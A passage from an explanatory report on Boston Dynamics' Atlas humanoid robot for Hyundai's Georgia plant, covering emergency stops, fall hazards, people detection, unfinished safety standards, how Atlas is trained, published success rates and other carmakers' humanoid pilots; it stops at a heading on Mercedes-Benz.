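Bollini said that everything Atlas needs to control its body safely runs on board. The robot does not rely on Orbit to stay upright or decide when to stop for a person. If the Wi-Fi fails, Atlas might be unable to start its next task, but it should still be able to walk back to its dock and report the problem over a cable. This division is sensible because metal and moving machines make it hard to guarantee a radio signal in a factory.

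### Why nobody can simply switch it off

When something goes wrong with an ordinary industrial robot arm, the safest response is usually to cut the power. The arm stays in place because brakes hold its joints and its base is bolted to the floor. But Atlas has to adjust its joints constantly to remain standing, so it falls over if the power is cut.

Safety engineers distinguish a Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, from a Category 1 stop, which uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a Category 0 stop on a walking humanoid can create a worse hazard than the one that prompted the stop. For instance, if a worker's sleeve were caught in the robot's hand, cutting power would bring the 90-kilogram robot down on them.

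Agility Robotics, a competitor, makes a humanoid called Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but a communication problem between the controller and the robot could make Digit fall. It later put the safety controller on board and added Category 1 stops.

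Atlas will have an emergency stop button on its back, and Bollini said operators will also be able to stop it from a handheld controller or from Orbit. He did not say whether the button cuts power immediately or lets the robot lower itself first. A worker has to come within arm's length of a malfunctioning robot to press the button. The controller and Orbit work from a distance but need a working connection.

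The company is also experimenting with spoken commands and gestures, such as crossed arms. Bollini would not rely on them for safety yet, because he cannot guarantee that a robot in a noisy factory will respond every time somebody shouts "stop". He was right to be strict, since a stop command that usually works could be more dangerous than having none if workers come to depend on it.

### Detecting people without a fence

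Factories have traditionally used cages to keep people away from strong robots. Boston Dynamics wants to avoid cages because they take up floor space and tie the robot to one spot, and customers would be buying a humanoid mainly for its flexibility. The company uses the term "fenceless guarding" for having the robot detect people and react to them by itself.

Bollini described two boundaries. Atlas works normally when everyone is at least two meters away. If somebody comes closer, it turns its head toward them, blinks its light and will probably pause. Within one meter, it starts to make itself safe by standing still, putting down what it is holding or slowly lowering its body, depending on what it was doing. The cameras also cover the area behind the robot, so it should react the same way to someone approaching from behind.

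The head movement and the light show people whether the robot has detected them, so anyone who gets no reaction knows to keep away. This is particularly useful with Atlas because people can't easily tell from its body what it will do next. Atlas can grab something behind it, which people don't expect from a figure facing away from them.

The handles Boston Dynamics put on the robot's back, which let workers move it safely when it is switched off, block part of the cameras' view. The designers accepted these blind spots and plan to compensate in software, for example by having the robot look around or change position. Containers, racks and car bodies will also hide people, and somebody who steps out from behind a rack may already be inside the two-meter boundary when the cameras first detect them.

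Detection also has to be very reliable. Suppose people come close to a robot 20 times an hour and it detects them 99.9% of the time. It would then miss somebody about once every 50 hours, or every six or seven shifts. Performance Level d, a common requirement for the safety functions of industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the standard is mainly about faults in the control system. But the gap between them shows why Boston Dynamics needs a detection system it can certify, not just one that does well in demonstrations. Bollini said the company formed a team early on to build one, but he did not say whether the system was finished or certified.

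People's habits are another difficulty. Boston Dynamics also recommends staying two meters away from Spot, but its designer Leland Hepler said that people become very comfortable around the robot, and that nobody in the company's offices pays it much attention. Spot is small and could not easily hurt anyone, but Metaplant workers who are used to the robot dog might be just as comfortable around Atlas, which is nearly two meters tall. Frequent pauses would also put pressure on managers to shrink the boundary. Bollini expects to relax it eventually, as the detection software improves.

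### What happens in a fall

Rodriguez said in an earlier Boston Dynamics webinar that keeping a legged robot upright had turned out to be an easy problem and was no longer a bottleneck. Four months later, the company's computing engineer said that robots in the lab "fall all the time", and that most companies show only videos in which they don't. Both can be true, because engineers in a lab push robots to their limits and test unfinished software, but a plant still has to plan for falls. MIT Technology Review reported that the Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, identified physical stability as the main safety concern with humanoids.

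If the 1.9-meter Atlas toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at roughly 7.5 meters per second (17 miles per hour), the square root of 3 × 9.81 × 1.9. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall would take about 1.3 seconds. That is enough time for an alert person to step aside, but not for someone bending over a container with their back turned.

A fall is more dangerous if the robot is carrying a load. With its center of mass about a meter up, the robot alone would release roughly 880 joules. Holding a 30-kilogram part at a height of 1.2 meters would raise the total to 1,240 joules, and a 50-kilogram part at the same height would raise it to 1,470. The part might also have sharp edges, and it could slide or roll well beyond where the robot lands.

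The load also makes a fall more likely. A 30-kilogram part held 40 centimeters in front of the body moves the combined center of mass about 10 centimeters forward, a large part of a foot's length. Atlas has to lean back to compensate, so if it suddenly let go, it would be leaning too far back. In an emergency, putting the part down slowly, as Bollini described, is therefore better than dropping it, provided the robot still has power and control.

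Atlas has padding and a thick, impact-resistant silicone ring around its face. These soften a bump but would do little to protect a person if the robot fell on them. Boston Dynamics does not appear to have published tests of the product version falling while carrying a load, or said whether the hands keep their grip when power fails.

The two-meter boundary may not be enough to protect people if Atlas falls. To set a safe distance from a moving robot, engineers normally add up how far a person walks while the machine reacts and stops, how far the machine moves in that time, and an allowance for measurement errors. POSITRON's *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a vendor's white paper, proposes adding a fourth term for humanoids, the "fall zone", to cover the space a toppling robot would hit. If Atlas needed 0.6 seconds to detect a person and stop, someone walking at 1.6 meters per second, the usual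 assumption, would cover about one meter. If the robot's arm moved another 0.3 meters, the total would be 1.3 meters before any allowance for measurement errors, which is well within the boundary. Adding 1.9 meters for a robot falling at full length would bring the total to 3.2 meters, well outside it.

Two meters may be enough to prevent a collision with a standing Atlas, but not to keep everyone clear of a falling one. Boston Dynamics could argue that Atlas will rarely fall in normal work, or that it can crumple downward instead of toppling. Either would be a good answer if the company had test results to support it.

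### The rules in late 2026

ISO 10218, published by the International Organization for Standardization, is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its use in a particular workplace, including applications in which people and robots share a space. The 2025 revision made the requirements for safety functions more explicit and added cybersecurity. The American version is R15.06. According to *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier on Security, 2023), these standards rest on safe design, protective measures and a rigorous risk assessment.

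The standard is useful for Atlas, but it grew out of experience with robot arms on fixed bases. *Safety in Motion* (Tech Briefs, 2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility Robotics, said existing standards do not cover the safety of humanoids. Standards for mobile robots don't resolve this. ISO is preparing one for industrial mobile robots, but its draft expressly excludes machines that balance actively. The United States has its own mobile robot standard, R15.08, and ANSI, the American standards body, lists a 2026 addition to it on the responsibilities of companies that use the robots.

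ISO 25785-1, the standard that would fit Atlas, was still unfinished in 2026. It is for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which means the responsible experts are reviewing the text and a wider round of comments and votes is still to come. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, which suits a car factory. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, so Atlas would be covered mainly because of its autonomous mode.

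Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, which is involved in the drafting. That timeline suggests publication around the middle of 2028, so if Hyundai starts using Atlas in January 2028, it will probably do so before the standard is published. A second part, on integrating such robots into workplaces, would be more relevant to the Metaplant, but it will follow separately and has no published date.

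US law does not require Hyundai to wait. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA, the agency that enforces the act, has no standard specifically for robots and does not approve machines before a factory uses them. It applies general rules, such as those on guarding machines and on controlling dangerous energy during repairs. Under the repair rules, a technician making one of those five-minute limb changes would have to disconnect the batteries and make sure the robot could not topple.

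ISO standards are voluntary in the United States unless a regulation or contract makes them binding, but inspectors and courts can still use them as evidence of what a careful employer should have known. Hyundai could therefore run Atlas legally in 2028 even if ISO 25785-1 is unfinished, but it would have to make its own case that the robot was safe.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What the public record shows for Atlas |
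|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (R15.06 in the US) | In force, revised in 2025; written mainly for robot arms | No published certificate or test report |
| R15.08, mobile robots | In force, with a 2026 part on users' duties | No published certificate or test report |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Draft; publication likely around mid-2028 | Cannot yet certify against it |
| US workplace safety law | In force; no approval before use | Depends on how Hyundai uses the robot |

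### Who thinks it is safe enough

In the webinar with Durbin, which DWM's *Can General Purpose Robots Bridge the Gap Between Humans and Machinery* (2025) covered that November, Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to certify the safety of a robot that balances dynamically. He expected factories to rely on a combination of certification, trust in the manufacturer and worker training. In July 2026, Bollini described safety functions that the company could certify and that customers' own safety teams could accept. He was describing a goal, and the company has not announced that Atlas has met it.

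Boston Dynamics is also helping to write the safety rules. Its representative Federico Vicentini belongs to the group leading the US delegation on ISO 25785-1, along with a project leader from Agility Robotics and a representative of the Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's trade body. Such industry involvement is normal for technical standards, and few people outside these companies know as much about how humanoids fail. But it gives the firms waiting to sell the robots a strong influence over what counts as safe. Novanta says the drafters want to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, which would make published test results more important.

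Specialists elsewhere are more doubtful about the industry as a whole. Wise said in 2025 that "zero" humanoids could safely share a space with people, even without handling the same objects. She explained that ordinary mobile robots stay safe by never touching anything, whereas a humanoid must touch things to be useful. She worked for a competitor, but her criticism also applied to her own company's robot, which she was then showing in a confined area. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research dealt with physical safety, and much less of it with cybersecurity or standards.

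None of these specialists appears to have tested the product version of Atlas, so their doubts are about humanoids in general. Those doubts matter more for assembly than for sequencing. In a sequencing area, Hyundai can mark off the floor and keep people several meters away, much as it would with an older machine. On an assembly line, Atlas would have to keep working while people are closer than the distance at which it now pauses. Hyundai wants it doing assembly work by 2030.

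## How Atlas is trained for factory work

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, which works as long as every part arrives in the same place. Sequencing is less orderly and involves thousands of different parts. Boston Dynamics therefore trains a policy for most of Atlas's movements instead of programming each one. A policy is a program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next.

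The company trains Atlas with two methods. In imitation learning, a person shows the robot how to do a task and a model learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the robot practices in simulation and receives a numerical reward for doing well. Roughly speaking, Atlas learns to handle parts through imitation learning and to move its body under a heavy load through reinforcement learning.

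### One task from start to finish

Hyundai has not fully described how Atlas learned any task at its Georgia training center, RMAC. The best-documented example comes from Boston Dynamics' laboratory, where Atlas learned to clear a cart of parts for Spot. Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute developed the policy that controls the robot during this task. Atlas takes robot legs from the cart, folds them and puts them on a shelf. It then pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and fills it with face plates. Finally, it turns around and moves handfuls of other parts from a second bin into a wheeled tub. The task is close to a sequencing worker's job, except that Atlas doesn't have to put any part into a particular slot.

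The training starts with teleoperation. The operator's headset shows the view from Atlas's head cameras, and the robot's hands copy the operator's one to one. In the first version, Atlas could crouch and reach but had to keep its feet still. Boston Dynamics then added trackers to the operator's feet so that the robot steps when the person does. Foot control matters for tasks such as taking something out of a container on the floor, because the operator has to put Atlas in a wide stance with bent knees to keep its legs from hitting the container.

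A separate controller keeps the robot balanced, so the operator doesn't have to. It repeatedly predicts how each movement will shift the robot's weight over a short period and picks the best correction, a technique called model predictive control. The Decoder reports that employees also record tasks in motion-capture suits. This doesn't require a robot, but software has to translate the movements because people and Atlas have different joints and proportions.

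Next, staff review the recordings, throw out poor ones, label the rest and give the operators feedback. Boston Dynamics found that good demonstrations were critical, which makes sense because a model also learns the mistakes in its training data. The engineers then train one policy on the data from all tasks and test it on a set of tasks, in simulation and on the robot. The results help them decide what to record next.

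The early policies failed when something unexpected happened, such as a part falling on the floor or a bin lid closing. Operators demonstrated how to recover, and the team retrained the network with the new examples instead of writing new code. The robot then began picking up what it had dropped. Jackowski considers this ability essential for sequencing, where the robot has to detect and respond to each way a pick or placement can go wrong.

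Besides a recording of the failure, an imitation policy needs a demonstration of the right response. An operator will therefore have to spend time on each new kind of mistake Atlas makes in Georgia before the robot improves.

For factory work, Atlas goes through two more stages, first practicing in RMAC's copy of a production area and then moving to the real line. Hyundai Motor Group plans to send improved software to the robots over the air and to keep retraining them with data from both places.

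### One model for the whole body

Boston Dynamics and Toyota trained a single model, which they call a large behavior model, to control Atlas's hands, torso and feet together. Many robots instead use one program for walking and another for their arms. The model has 450 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which makes it far smaller than today's leading language models.

The model receives images from the head cameras 30 times a second, readings of the robot's own posture (proprioception), and a short written instruction. It outputs target positions for the fingers, hands, neck, torso and feet. The model predictive controller then works out how the robot can reach those targets without falling over, just as it does for a human operator. Because the model and the operator control the robot through the same interface, the engineers can use recordings of the operator directly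 as training examples.

The model predicts 48 steps of movement, or 1.6 seconds, at a time. Atlas usually carries out the first 24 steps and then makes a new prediction from fresh images. If a part slips just after a prediction, the model may take up to 0.8 seconds to respond, although the balance controller keeps working during that time.

The training method is called flow matching. In its standard form, it takes a demonstrated movement *a* and some random noise *ε* of the same size, and mixes them:

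x = (1 − t)ε + ta, with t between 0 and 1

The network *v* sees this mixture, the value of *t* and the robot's observations *o*. Training adjusts it to make the following error as small as possible on average:

‖v(x, t, o) − (a − ε)‖²

The network learns which direction leads from noise toward a sensible movement. Once trained, it starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in that direction to produce a movement the robot can carry out.

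Flow matching helps when operators demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them grip a suspension strut from the left and half from the right. A simpler model that predicted the average of the demonstrations would send the robot's hand to the middle and miss. Flow matching can learn that both grips work and produce one of them.

The team also ran Atlas's trained policy at 1.5 to 2 times the demonstrated speed without much loss in performance. If an operator takes 90 seconds to fetch and place a part, the policy might take 45 to 60, which could be fast enough for a line that builds a car a minute. Boston Dynamics warned that some tasks can't be sped up this way, and moving a heavy part that swings is probably one of them.

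The training data came from Atlas, a test stand with only Atlas's upper body, and Toyota's own robots. On the test stand, a single policy could tie rope, spread a tablecloth and handle a 22-pound (10-kilogram) car tire. It is very hard to program a robot by hand to manipulate soft objects like rope, so the result is encouraging for later work with seat belts and wiring.

Boston Dynamics did not publish how much data it used. *From teleoperation to autonomy* (Oitzman, 2025), an article about a podcast with Kuindersma, initially reported 20 hours of teleoperation. Two weeks later, The Robot Report withdrew the figure because the true amount was larger, but did not give a new one.

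### Reinforcement learning for balance and heavy loads

Demonstrations work less well for heavy objects. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi of Boston Dynamics wrote that most policies trained on demonstrations depend too much on cameras, make contact only with the fingers and handle almost exclusively light objects. A person lifting a refrigerator leans into it, feels its weight and uses their arms and chest. An operator holding two plastic controllers can't feel that weight, so the demonstration lacks the most important information.

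In 2026, the company had Atlas practice lifting a mini-fridge in simulation. Engineers made a simple animation of the lift, then rewarded the simulated robot for staying close to the animation and keeping the fridge in position while simulated forces pushed and pulled on both the robot and the fridge. Atlas practiced for millions of simulated hours on many processors in parallel.

The simulation also varied the weight of the fridge, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. Engineers call this domain randomization, and it is meant to make the real world look like one more variation. The policy trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), but the real robot moved a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) with loose objects shifting inside. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that Atlas came to do the move "very consistently" but did not say how many times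 it tried.

A research paper gives more detail on the method. Boston Dynamics began working on reinforcement learning for Atlas with the RAI Institute, a separate robotics laboratory, in a partnership announced in February 2025. A year later Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, described how their teams had taught Atlas to walk, jog, crawl, turn cartwheels and breakdance by imitating recorded human movement. The policy sees the robot's current posture, the next posture in the recording and its own last action. It then adds a small correction *a* to the recorded joint angle:

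target angle = recorded angle + a

A simple controller on each joint pulls it toward the target, much like a damped spring. Since the recording supplies most of the movement, the policy only has to learn the corrections. When the researchers made the policy produce the whole joint command, it performed worse than any other version they tried.

Two other tricks made training faster. The program split each recording into short pieces and practiced the ones it failed most often. For the hardest movements, an artificial force held the simulated robot up at first, then faded as the robot improved. Each skill took about ten hours of training on one Nvidia L4, a modest data-center processor.

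Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage over the older controller, which uses model predictive control, for jobs with unusual contact between the body and its surroundings. In a simulated comparison on six movements, reinforcement learning managed all six, while model predictive control was about as good at walking but failed completely at three of the other five.

These policies only control the body's movement and can't sort parts. They don't use cameras, and they assume a flat floor that isn't slippery. In the walking test on the real robot, Atlas's joints differed from the recording by an average of 0.057 radians, or about 3 degrees. An error that size at the shoulder would move a hand 80 centimeters away by about 4.5 centimeters, enough to miss a slot on a dolly. An error like this doesn't matter much while walking, but to place a part the robot has to correct itself using its cameras.

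### What the success rates show

Boston Dynamics has released many videos of Atlas but very few success rates, and none for the Spot parts or the fridge. Sleiman and colleagues reported "consistent success" over several trials of each skill, but they gave a count for only one repeated test, in which a different, smaller robot, the Unitree G1, climbed onto and down from a 75-centimeter box in five out of five attempts. Other researchers have published better numbers, but not for Atlas in a factory.

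*FORGE* (2026) tested a humanoid on a job similar to moving containers, in which it had to squat, lift a box and carry it to another place. The researchers trained one policy on 320 demonstrations, 80 for each of four loads, and ran 20 trials with each load on the real robot. The policy succeeded in every trial with an empty box and with a 0.5-kilogram load, and in 18 of the 20 trials with each of the one- and two-kilogram loads. These loads are much lighter than the 30 kilograms Atlas is supposed to lift repeatedly.

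A policy trained on similar data can fail at a harder task. *LEGS* (2026) trained three models on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each task. On the easiest task, the models succeeded in two to eight of ten trials. On the hardest, all three failed every trial, but they succeeded in two to six of ten when trained instead on 200 examples generated in a realistic simulation. The simulated examples helped most with picking and placing, which is the main part of sequencing, and made little difference to walking.

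*ATLAS* (2026), named after a training method rather than the robot, gives more reason for optimism. The method learned from a single video of a person and succeeded in 87 of 90 attempts at three simulated picking tasks. A standard policy trained on 100 robot demonstrations of each task succeeded in 32. But the tasks allowed errors of about a centimeter, and the researchers credited the scores mainly to the software around the policy, which adapted the person's movement to each scene.

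| Study | Task | Training data | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Atlas sorts Spot parts | More than 20 hours of teleoperation | Not published | Not published |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Atlas lifts and carries a fridge | One animation, millions of simulated hours | Not published | Not published |
| Sleiman and colleagues | Unitree G1 climbs onto and off a box | Videos of a person, about 10 hours' training per skill | 5 | 5 |
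| *FORGE* | Humanoid carries a box of up to 2 kg | 320 demonstrations | 80 | 76 |
| *LEGS*, hardest task | Humanoid walks, picks and places | 50 teleoperated demonstrations | 30, over three models | 0 |
| *LEGS*, hardest task | Same | 200 simulated examples | 30, over three models | 13 |
| *ATLAS* | Three simulated picking tasks | One video of a person | 90 | 87 |

Results also vary widely between models. *HUMANO* (2026) compared six standard policies on ten whole-body tasks and found average success rates between 2% and 22%. The best policy pushed a dolly 84% of the time, but none of the six pressed a button on a table in more than 4% of attempts. Atlas may do better, since Boston Dynamics probably has better data and a better robot than most of these groups. But because success varies so much by task, a good video of one task is weak evidence that a robot can do another.

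Even a perfect score in a small test is weak evidence that a robot is reliable enough for a factory. *FORGE* reports that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. Hyundai would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a robot gets at least 99% of parts right, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. None of the published tests on a real robot comes close to either number.

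### The training center in Georgia

Hyundai could run tests of that size at RMAC. The center began pilot operation on the Metaplant site in June 2026, and the group announced full operation on September 22. Atlas had already sorted roof racks at the factory in 2025, but the center gives it a permanent place to practice without interfering with production.

Trainers at the center control the robots by teleoperation, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese report on Boston Dynamics' announcement. The training tasks, such as preparing materials, sorting parts and lifting wheels, all consist of picking things up, carrying them and putting them down. This matches the plan for 2028, and neither company has announced any training in installing parts on cars.

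Neither company appears to have disclosed how many robots or trainers work at RMAC. Those numbers largely determine how many demonstrations and test runs the center can complete each day. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) said it had committed its whole 2026 output to RMAC and Google DeepMind, without giving the size of either fleet. The September film shows at least two robots working at once.

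Hyundai wants to make RMAC ten times larger but has given conflicting dates. At the August investor day, Hyundai Motor Company promised the expansion by the end of 2026, and the Korean report *현대차, ‘차’에서 ‘로봇’으로 확장…2030년 영업익률 9% 이상 목표* (설, 2026) specified that the center's site would grow tenfold by then. In September, Lee reported that the group would build a separate facility at the Metaplant in 2027. Boston Dynamics likewise planned to move the center in 2027 to a new building on the campus with about ten times the space.

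The building will probably open in 2027, since the statements giving that date are later and more specific. Hyundai may have meant in August that it would secure or prepare the land by the end of 2026, which would make both dates correct. If the building opens late in 2027, Atlas will have only a few months to train there before January 2028, the earliest it could start work. Much of the preparation for its first jobs would then have to happen in the current, much smaller center.

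### What Google DeepMind and Nvidia contribute

Google DeepMind's role is to help Atlas handle things it has not seen before. DeepMind develops Gemini Robotics, a family of models that combine vision and language with robot control. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, told The Robot Report that collecting real-world data is expensive, so DeepMind is looking for ways to let Atlas learn without seeing every object in advance. For example, a policy trained on ten kinds of bracket would ideally handle an eleventh without new demonstrations.

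The two companies were already connected through Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' chief technology officer, who left in November 2025 after nearly two decades to run robot hardware engineering at DeepMind. The partnership followed in January, with a promise of a fleet of Atlas robots for DeepMind's researchers.

DeepMind has since released two new models. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that controls a robot from its feet to its fingertips, which a humanoid needs. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor meant to be more dexterous, reliable and safe. DeepMind's models are advancing quickly, but it also tested the November version on a humanoid at Mercedes-Benz, so Hyundai can't count on having them to itself.

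Hyundai's gains from the partnership are less clear. The partners don't appear to have published a success rate for Atlas running a Gemini model on car parts, or said whether the robots at RMAC use Gemini. Boston Dynamics also has the models it built with Toyota, so its plan doesn't depend entirely on DeepMind. For now, the partnership looks more like a good way to keep options open than part of the preparation for the first sequencing job.

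The product version of Atlas uses Nvidia chips, and Hyundai plans to train the robot with Nvidia's data-center hardware and simulation software. Hyundai and Nvidia's alliance, which also covers cars and factories, dates from January 2025, a year before DeepMind's partnership with Boston Dynamics. The two companies have signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry to develop what they call physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the real world through machines.

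Hyundai and Nvidia expanded their alliance in June 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Chung in Seoul and said afterward that they were "very very close" to turning robotics into an industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*. The plans included a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in Korea. Those are still promises, but Nvidia's processors already run the robot, and they trained the policies in the *ZEST* experiments. The processors are also available to every competitor, so they help Atlas but give Hyundai little advantage.

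### Can Atlas learn most tasks in under a day?

Hyundai Motor Group said in its January announcement that "most tasks can be taught in under a day", and Boston Dynamics made a similar claim in its history of Atlas. But in their account of the fridge experiment, Boston Dynamics engineers Rodriguez and colleagues called "as little as a day" one of their goals for training and deploying a new behavior, and said that training for the fridge had taken longer.

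There is decent evidence that some training can be that fast. Sleiman and colleagues described filming a movement in the morning, training during the day and running it on the robot in the evening. Rodriguez and colleagues could train a policy one day and test it the next. Both groups were training body movements through reinforcement learning in simulation, where many hours of practice take little real time.

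Tasks that need demonstrations take longer. If demonstrating how to place one part takes a minute and resetting the scene takes another, one operator can record at most 240 examples in an eight-hour shift. *FORGE* used 320 demonstrations for carrying one kind of box. Several operators with several robots could collect that many in a morning, leaving the rest of the day for training. Russ Tedrake, who leads the work on Atlas at the Toyota Research Institute, argues that stronger models will need fewer demonstrations for each new skill. That is plausible, but the team has not published a curve showing how many demonstrations Atlas needed last year and how many it needs now.

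Hyundai also doesn't define "taught" in its claim. A robot that places a strut correctly nine times out of ten has, in an ordinary sense, learned the task, but it would make 96 mistakes a day at a station handling 960 parts daily. At one placement a minute, a single robot would need 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts, to prove 99.9% accuracy with 3,000 successful placements. Seven robots could finish in one shift, which is a good reason to want a bigger training center. Any failure would mean more trials, and probably more training.

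New parts are a bigger problem than new tasks. If sequencing struts and sequencing engine covers count as separate tasks, a plant with 1,000 parts to sort would need almost three years of one team's work, at a day per part. One-day training is only really useful to Hyundai if each lesson covers many parts. DeepMind's research on unfamiliar objects and Boston Dynamics' choice of one general model over many specialized ones therefore matter more than the speed of any single lesson.

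The day of teaching also doesn't include the safety assessment of the work area or the first connection to a plant's software, which Durbin expects to take months. Most of that work shouldn't have to be repeated for the second and third job at the same plant. Hyundai's claim probably means that a first working version of a simple task may take about a day once everything else is in place, not that Atlas could start a new production job the next morning.

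### Can one robot's skill go to all of them at once?

The second advantage of learned policies is that a factory doesn't have to train each robot separately. Boston Dynamics says it can redeploy learned behaviors across a fleet. Copying the software is easy. A model with 450 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 0.9 gigabytes, which a robot could download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in a little more than a minute.

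The design of Atlas should help too. It uses so few types of actuator that engineers can model it accurately in simulation. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that a behavior that looks good in simulation generally looks good on the real machine. If the simulation closely matches one robot, two robots of the same design are probably similar to each other too.

But not all Atlas robots have the same design. The large behavior model controlled a research robot with 50 degrees of freedom, whereas the product version has 56. The robot that lifted the fridge used an older gripper, and Boston Dynamics was already trying out a more dexterous one. A policy trained to close one hand with the right force won't automatically work with another. Sleiman and colleagues applied their training method to robots as different as Atlas and the four-legged Spot, but trained separate policies for each. This suggests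 the company can retrain quickly when the hardware changes, but not that one policy will work on every version.

Wear adds smaller differences. After a year of lifting struts, one robot may have looser joints and a scratched camera, while another has a new arm. Randomizing friction and motor strength during training helps with these differences, within limits.

Differences between workstations may matter even more. The box-climbing experiment on the Unitree G1 roughly illustrates the problem. The robot succeeded every time it started within 10 centimeters of the usual distance and about 17 degrees of the usual angle, the range it had practiced, but only occasionally outside that range. It worked without cameras, so Atlas should be more adaptable, but a policy that works at one parts rack may still fail at another with darker compartments, taller shelves or containers from a different supplier.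 Hyundai would need to test the policy at each type of station, even if installing it takes only a minute.

Copying also spreads mistakes. If a new version of a policy handles one part slightly worse, every robot that receives it will make the same error, perhaps on the same morning. People make different mistakes at different times, which is easier for a factory to handle. The usual precaution is to install a new skill or update on a few robots and watch them for several days before sending it to the rest.

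### Retraining with data from the factory

Hyundai hopes to solve most of these problems by continuously retraining the policies with data from the Metaplant. According to The Korea Daily, Boston Dynamics compares this with how language models improved as developers gave them more text, and argues that Atlas needs experience outside the laboratory.

The factory will be especially useful for finding rare failures. If a robot makes about one error a day, engineers will need months to collect 100 examples from it, but only about a day with 100 such robots. The plant's software could also help label the errors, because it records which part belongs in each slot, and an installer will notice a wrong part.

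To teach Atlas how to grip, Hyundai needs recordings of the robot itself doing the work, with camera images, joint positions and touch readings. Most of the data the Metaplant collects today, such as stock levels and the positions of cars, can be used to decide what Atlas should fetch but doesn't show how a hand should grip it.

The cycle therefore can't do much until a good number of robots are working in the factory, reliably enough for the factory to keep them. The first policies Hyundai uses in 2028 will have to rely mostly on demonstrations from RMAC, simulation and any trials the group runs at the plant before then.

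## What humanoid robots have done in other car factories

Several other carmakers have tried humanoid robots at their production sites, and their results are the best outside evidence for judging whether Hyundai can meet its 2028 date. BMW's robots have the longest published record, and those at Mercedes-Benz have a published success rate for a job very similar to parts sequencing. No carmaker appears to have published the hours, speed, errors and amount of human help all for a single trial.

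### BMW's 11 months with Figure 02

BMW tested two Figure 02 robots, made by the California company Figure AI, in the body shop of its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots took sheet metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot arm welded them. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), they ran for 1,250 hours over 11 months, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped build more than 30,000 X3 cars.

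That works out to three parts per car and an average of 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. A sequencing robot that supplies one part per car on a line that builds a car every minute must supply 60 an hour. The robot at BMW worked at about the pace this job requires, although it moved parts only a short distance.

Assembly Magazine describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would come to about 2,400 hours per robot over 11 months. The two robots together logged about half that, so they can't have worked full shifts throughout and presumably built up to them. Spartanburg assembles more than 1,500 vehicles a day on two shifts, according to BMW Group, so the robots helped build less than a tenth of the plant's output over the period.

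Figure's own account of the BMW pilot gives the robots' targets as 84 seconds for a full cycle, more than 99% of parts placed correctly in each shift, and no human interventions. Figure does not appear to have published how often the robots met these targets. At 84 seconds per car, their 1,250 hours would have been enough for about 53,000 cars, but the actual total was 30,000. The robots may have spent the remaining time waiting for the line or stopped for repairs and help, but the totals don't separate the two.

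BMW concluded that humanoids can safely perform precise, repeatable work under real production conditions, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. It also ordered more of them, which is probably better evidence that it was satisfied than its statement.

### BMW moves on to sequencing

BMW's next job for humanoids is sequencing parts, the same job Hyundai has chosen for Atlas. Torka announced in a company release that the successor model, Figure 03, would start on "complex sequencing applications in logistics" at Spartanburg. The robot sorts loose components from delivery containers into trolleys, which a tugger or a driverless vehicle takes to the line.

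In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, a reporter describes watching Figure 03 take mixed parts from bins and arrange them on a trolley in the order the line would need them. The article doesn't give the robot's speed, its error count or how long it worked, and a visit arranged by the carmaker doesn't show how the robot performs over a full shift. But it does show a competitor doing Atlas's first task in an American car plant in 2026, more than a year before Hyundai's earliest start date.

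Figure added hardware for this work, including touch sensors in the hands, cameras in the palms and wireless charging, according to The Robot Report. A palm camera should help when the robot reaches into a dark container and its own arm blocks the view from the head. Atlas relies on the cameras in its head.

At its Leipzig plant in Germany, BMW has also been testing AEON, a robot from the technology company Hexagon that has a human-like upper body on wheels instead of legs. BMW ran a first test in December 2025 and planned a pilot from summer 2026 in high-voltage battery assembly and component manufacturing. Volvo has begun training AEON robots for its plant in Ghent, Belgium, and wants them in production by mid-2027, according to *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (Guyot, 2026). Both projects support the argument that a car factory with level floors may not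 need legged robots, which can fall over.

### The 96% result at Mercedes-Benz

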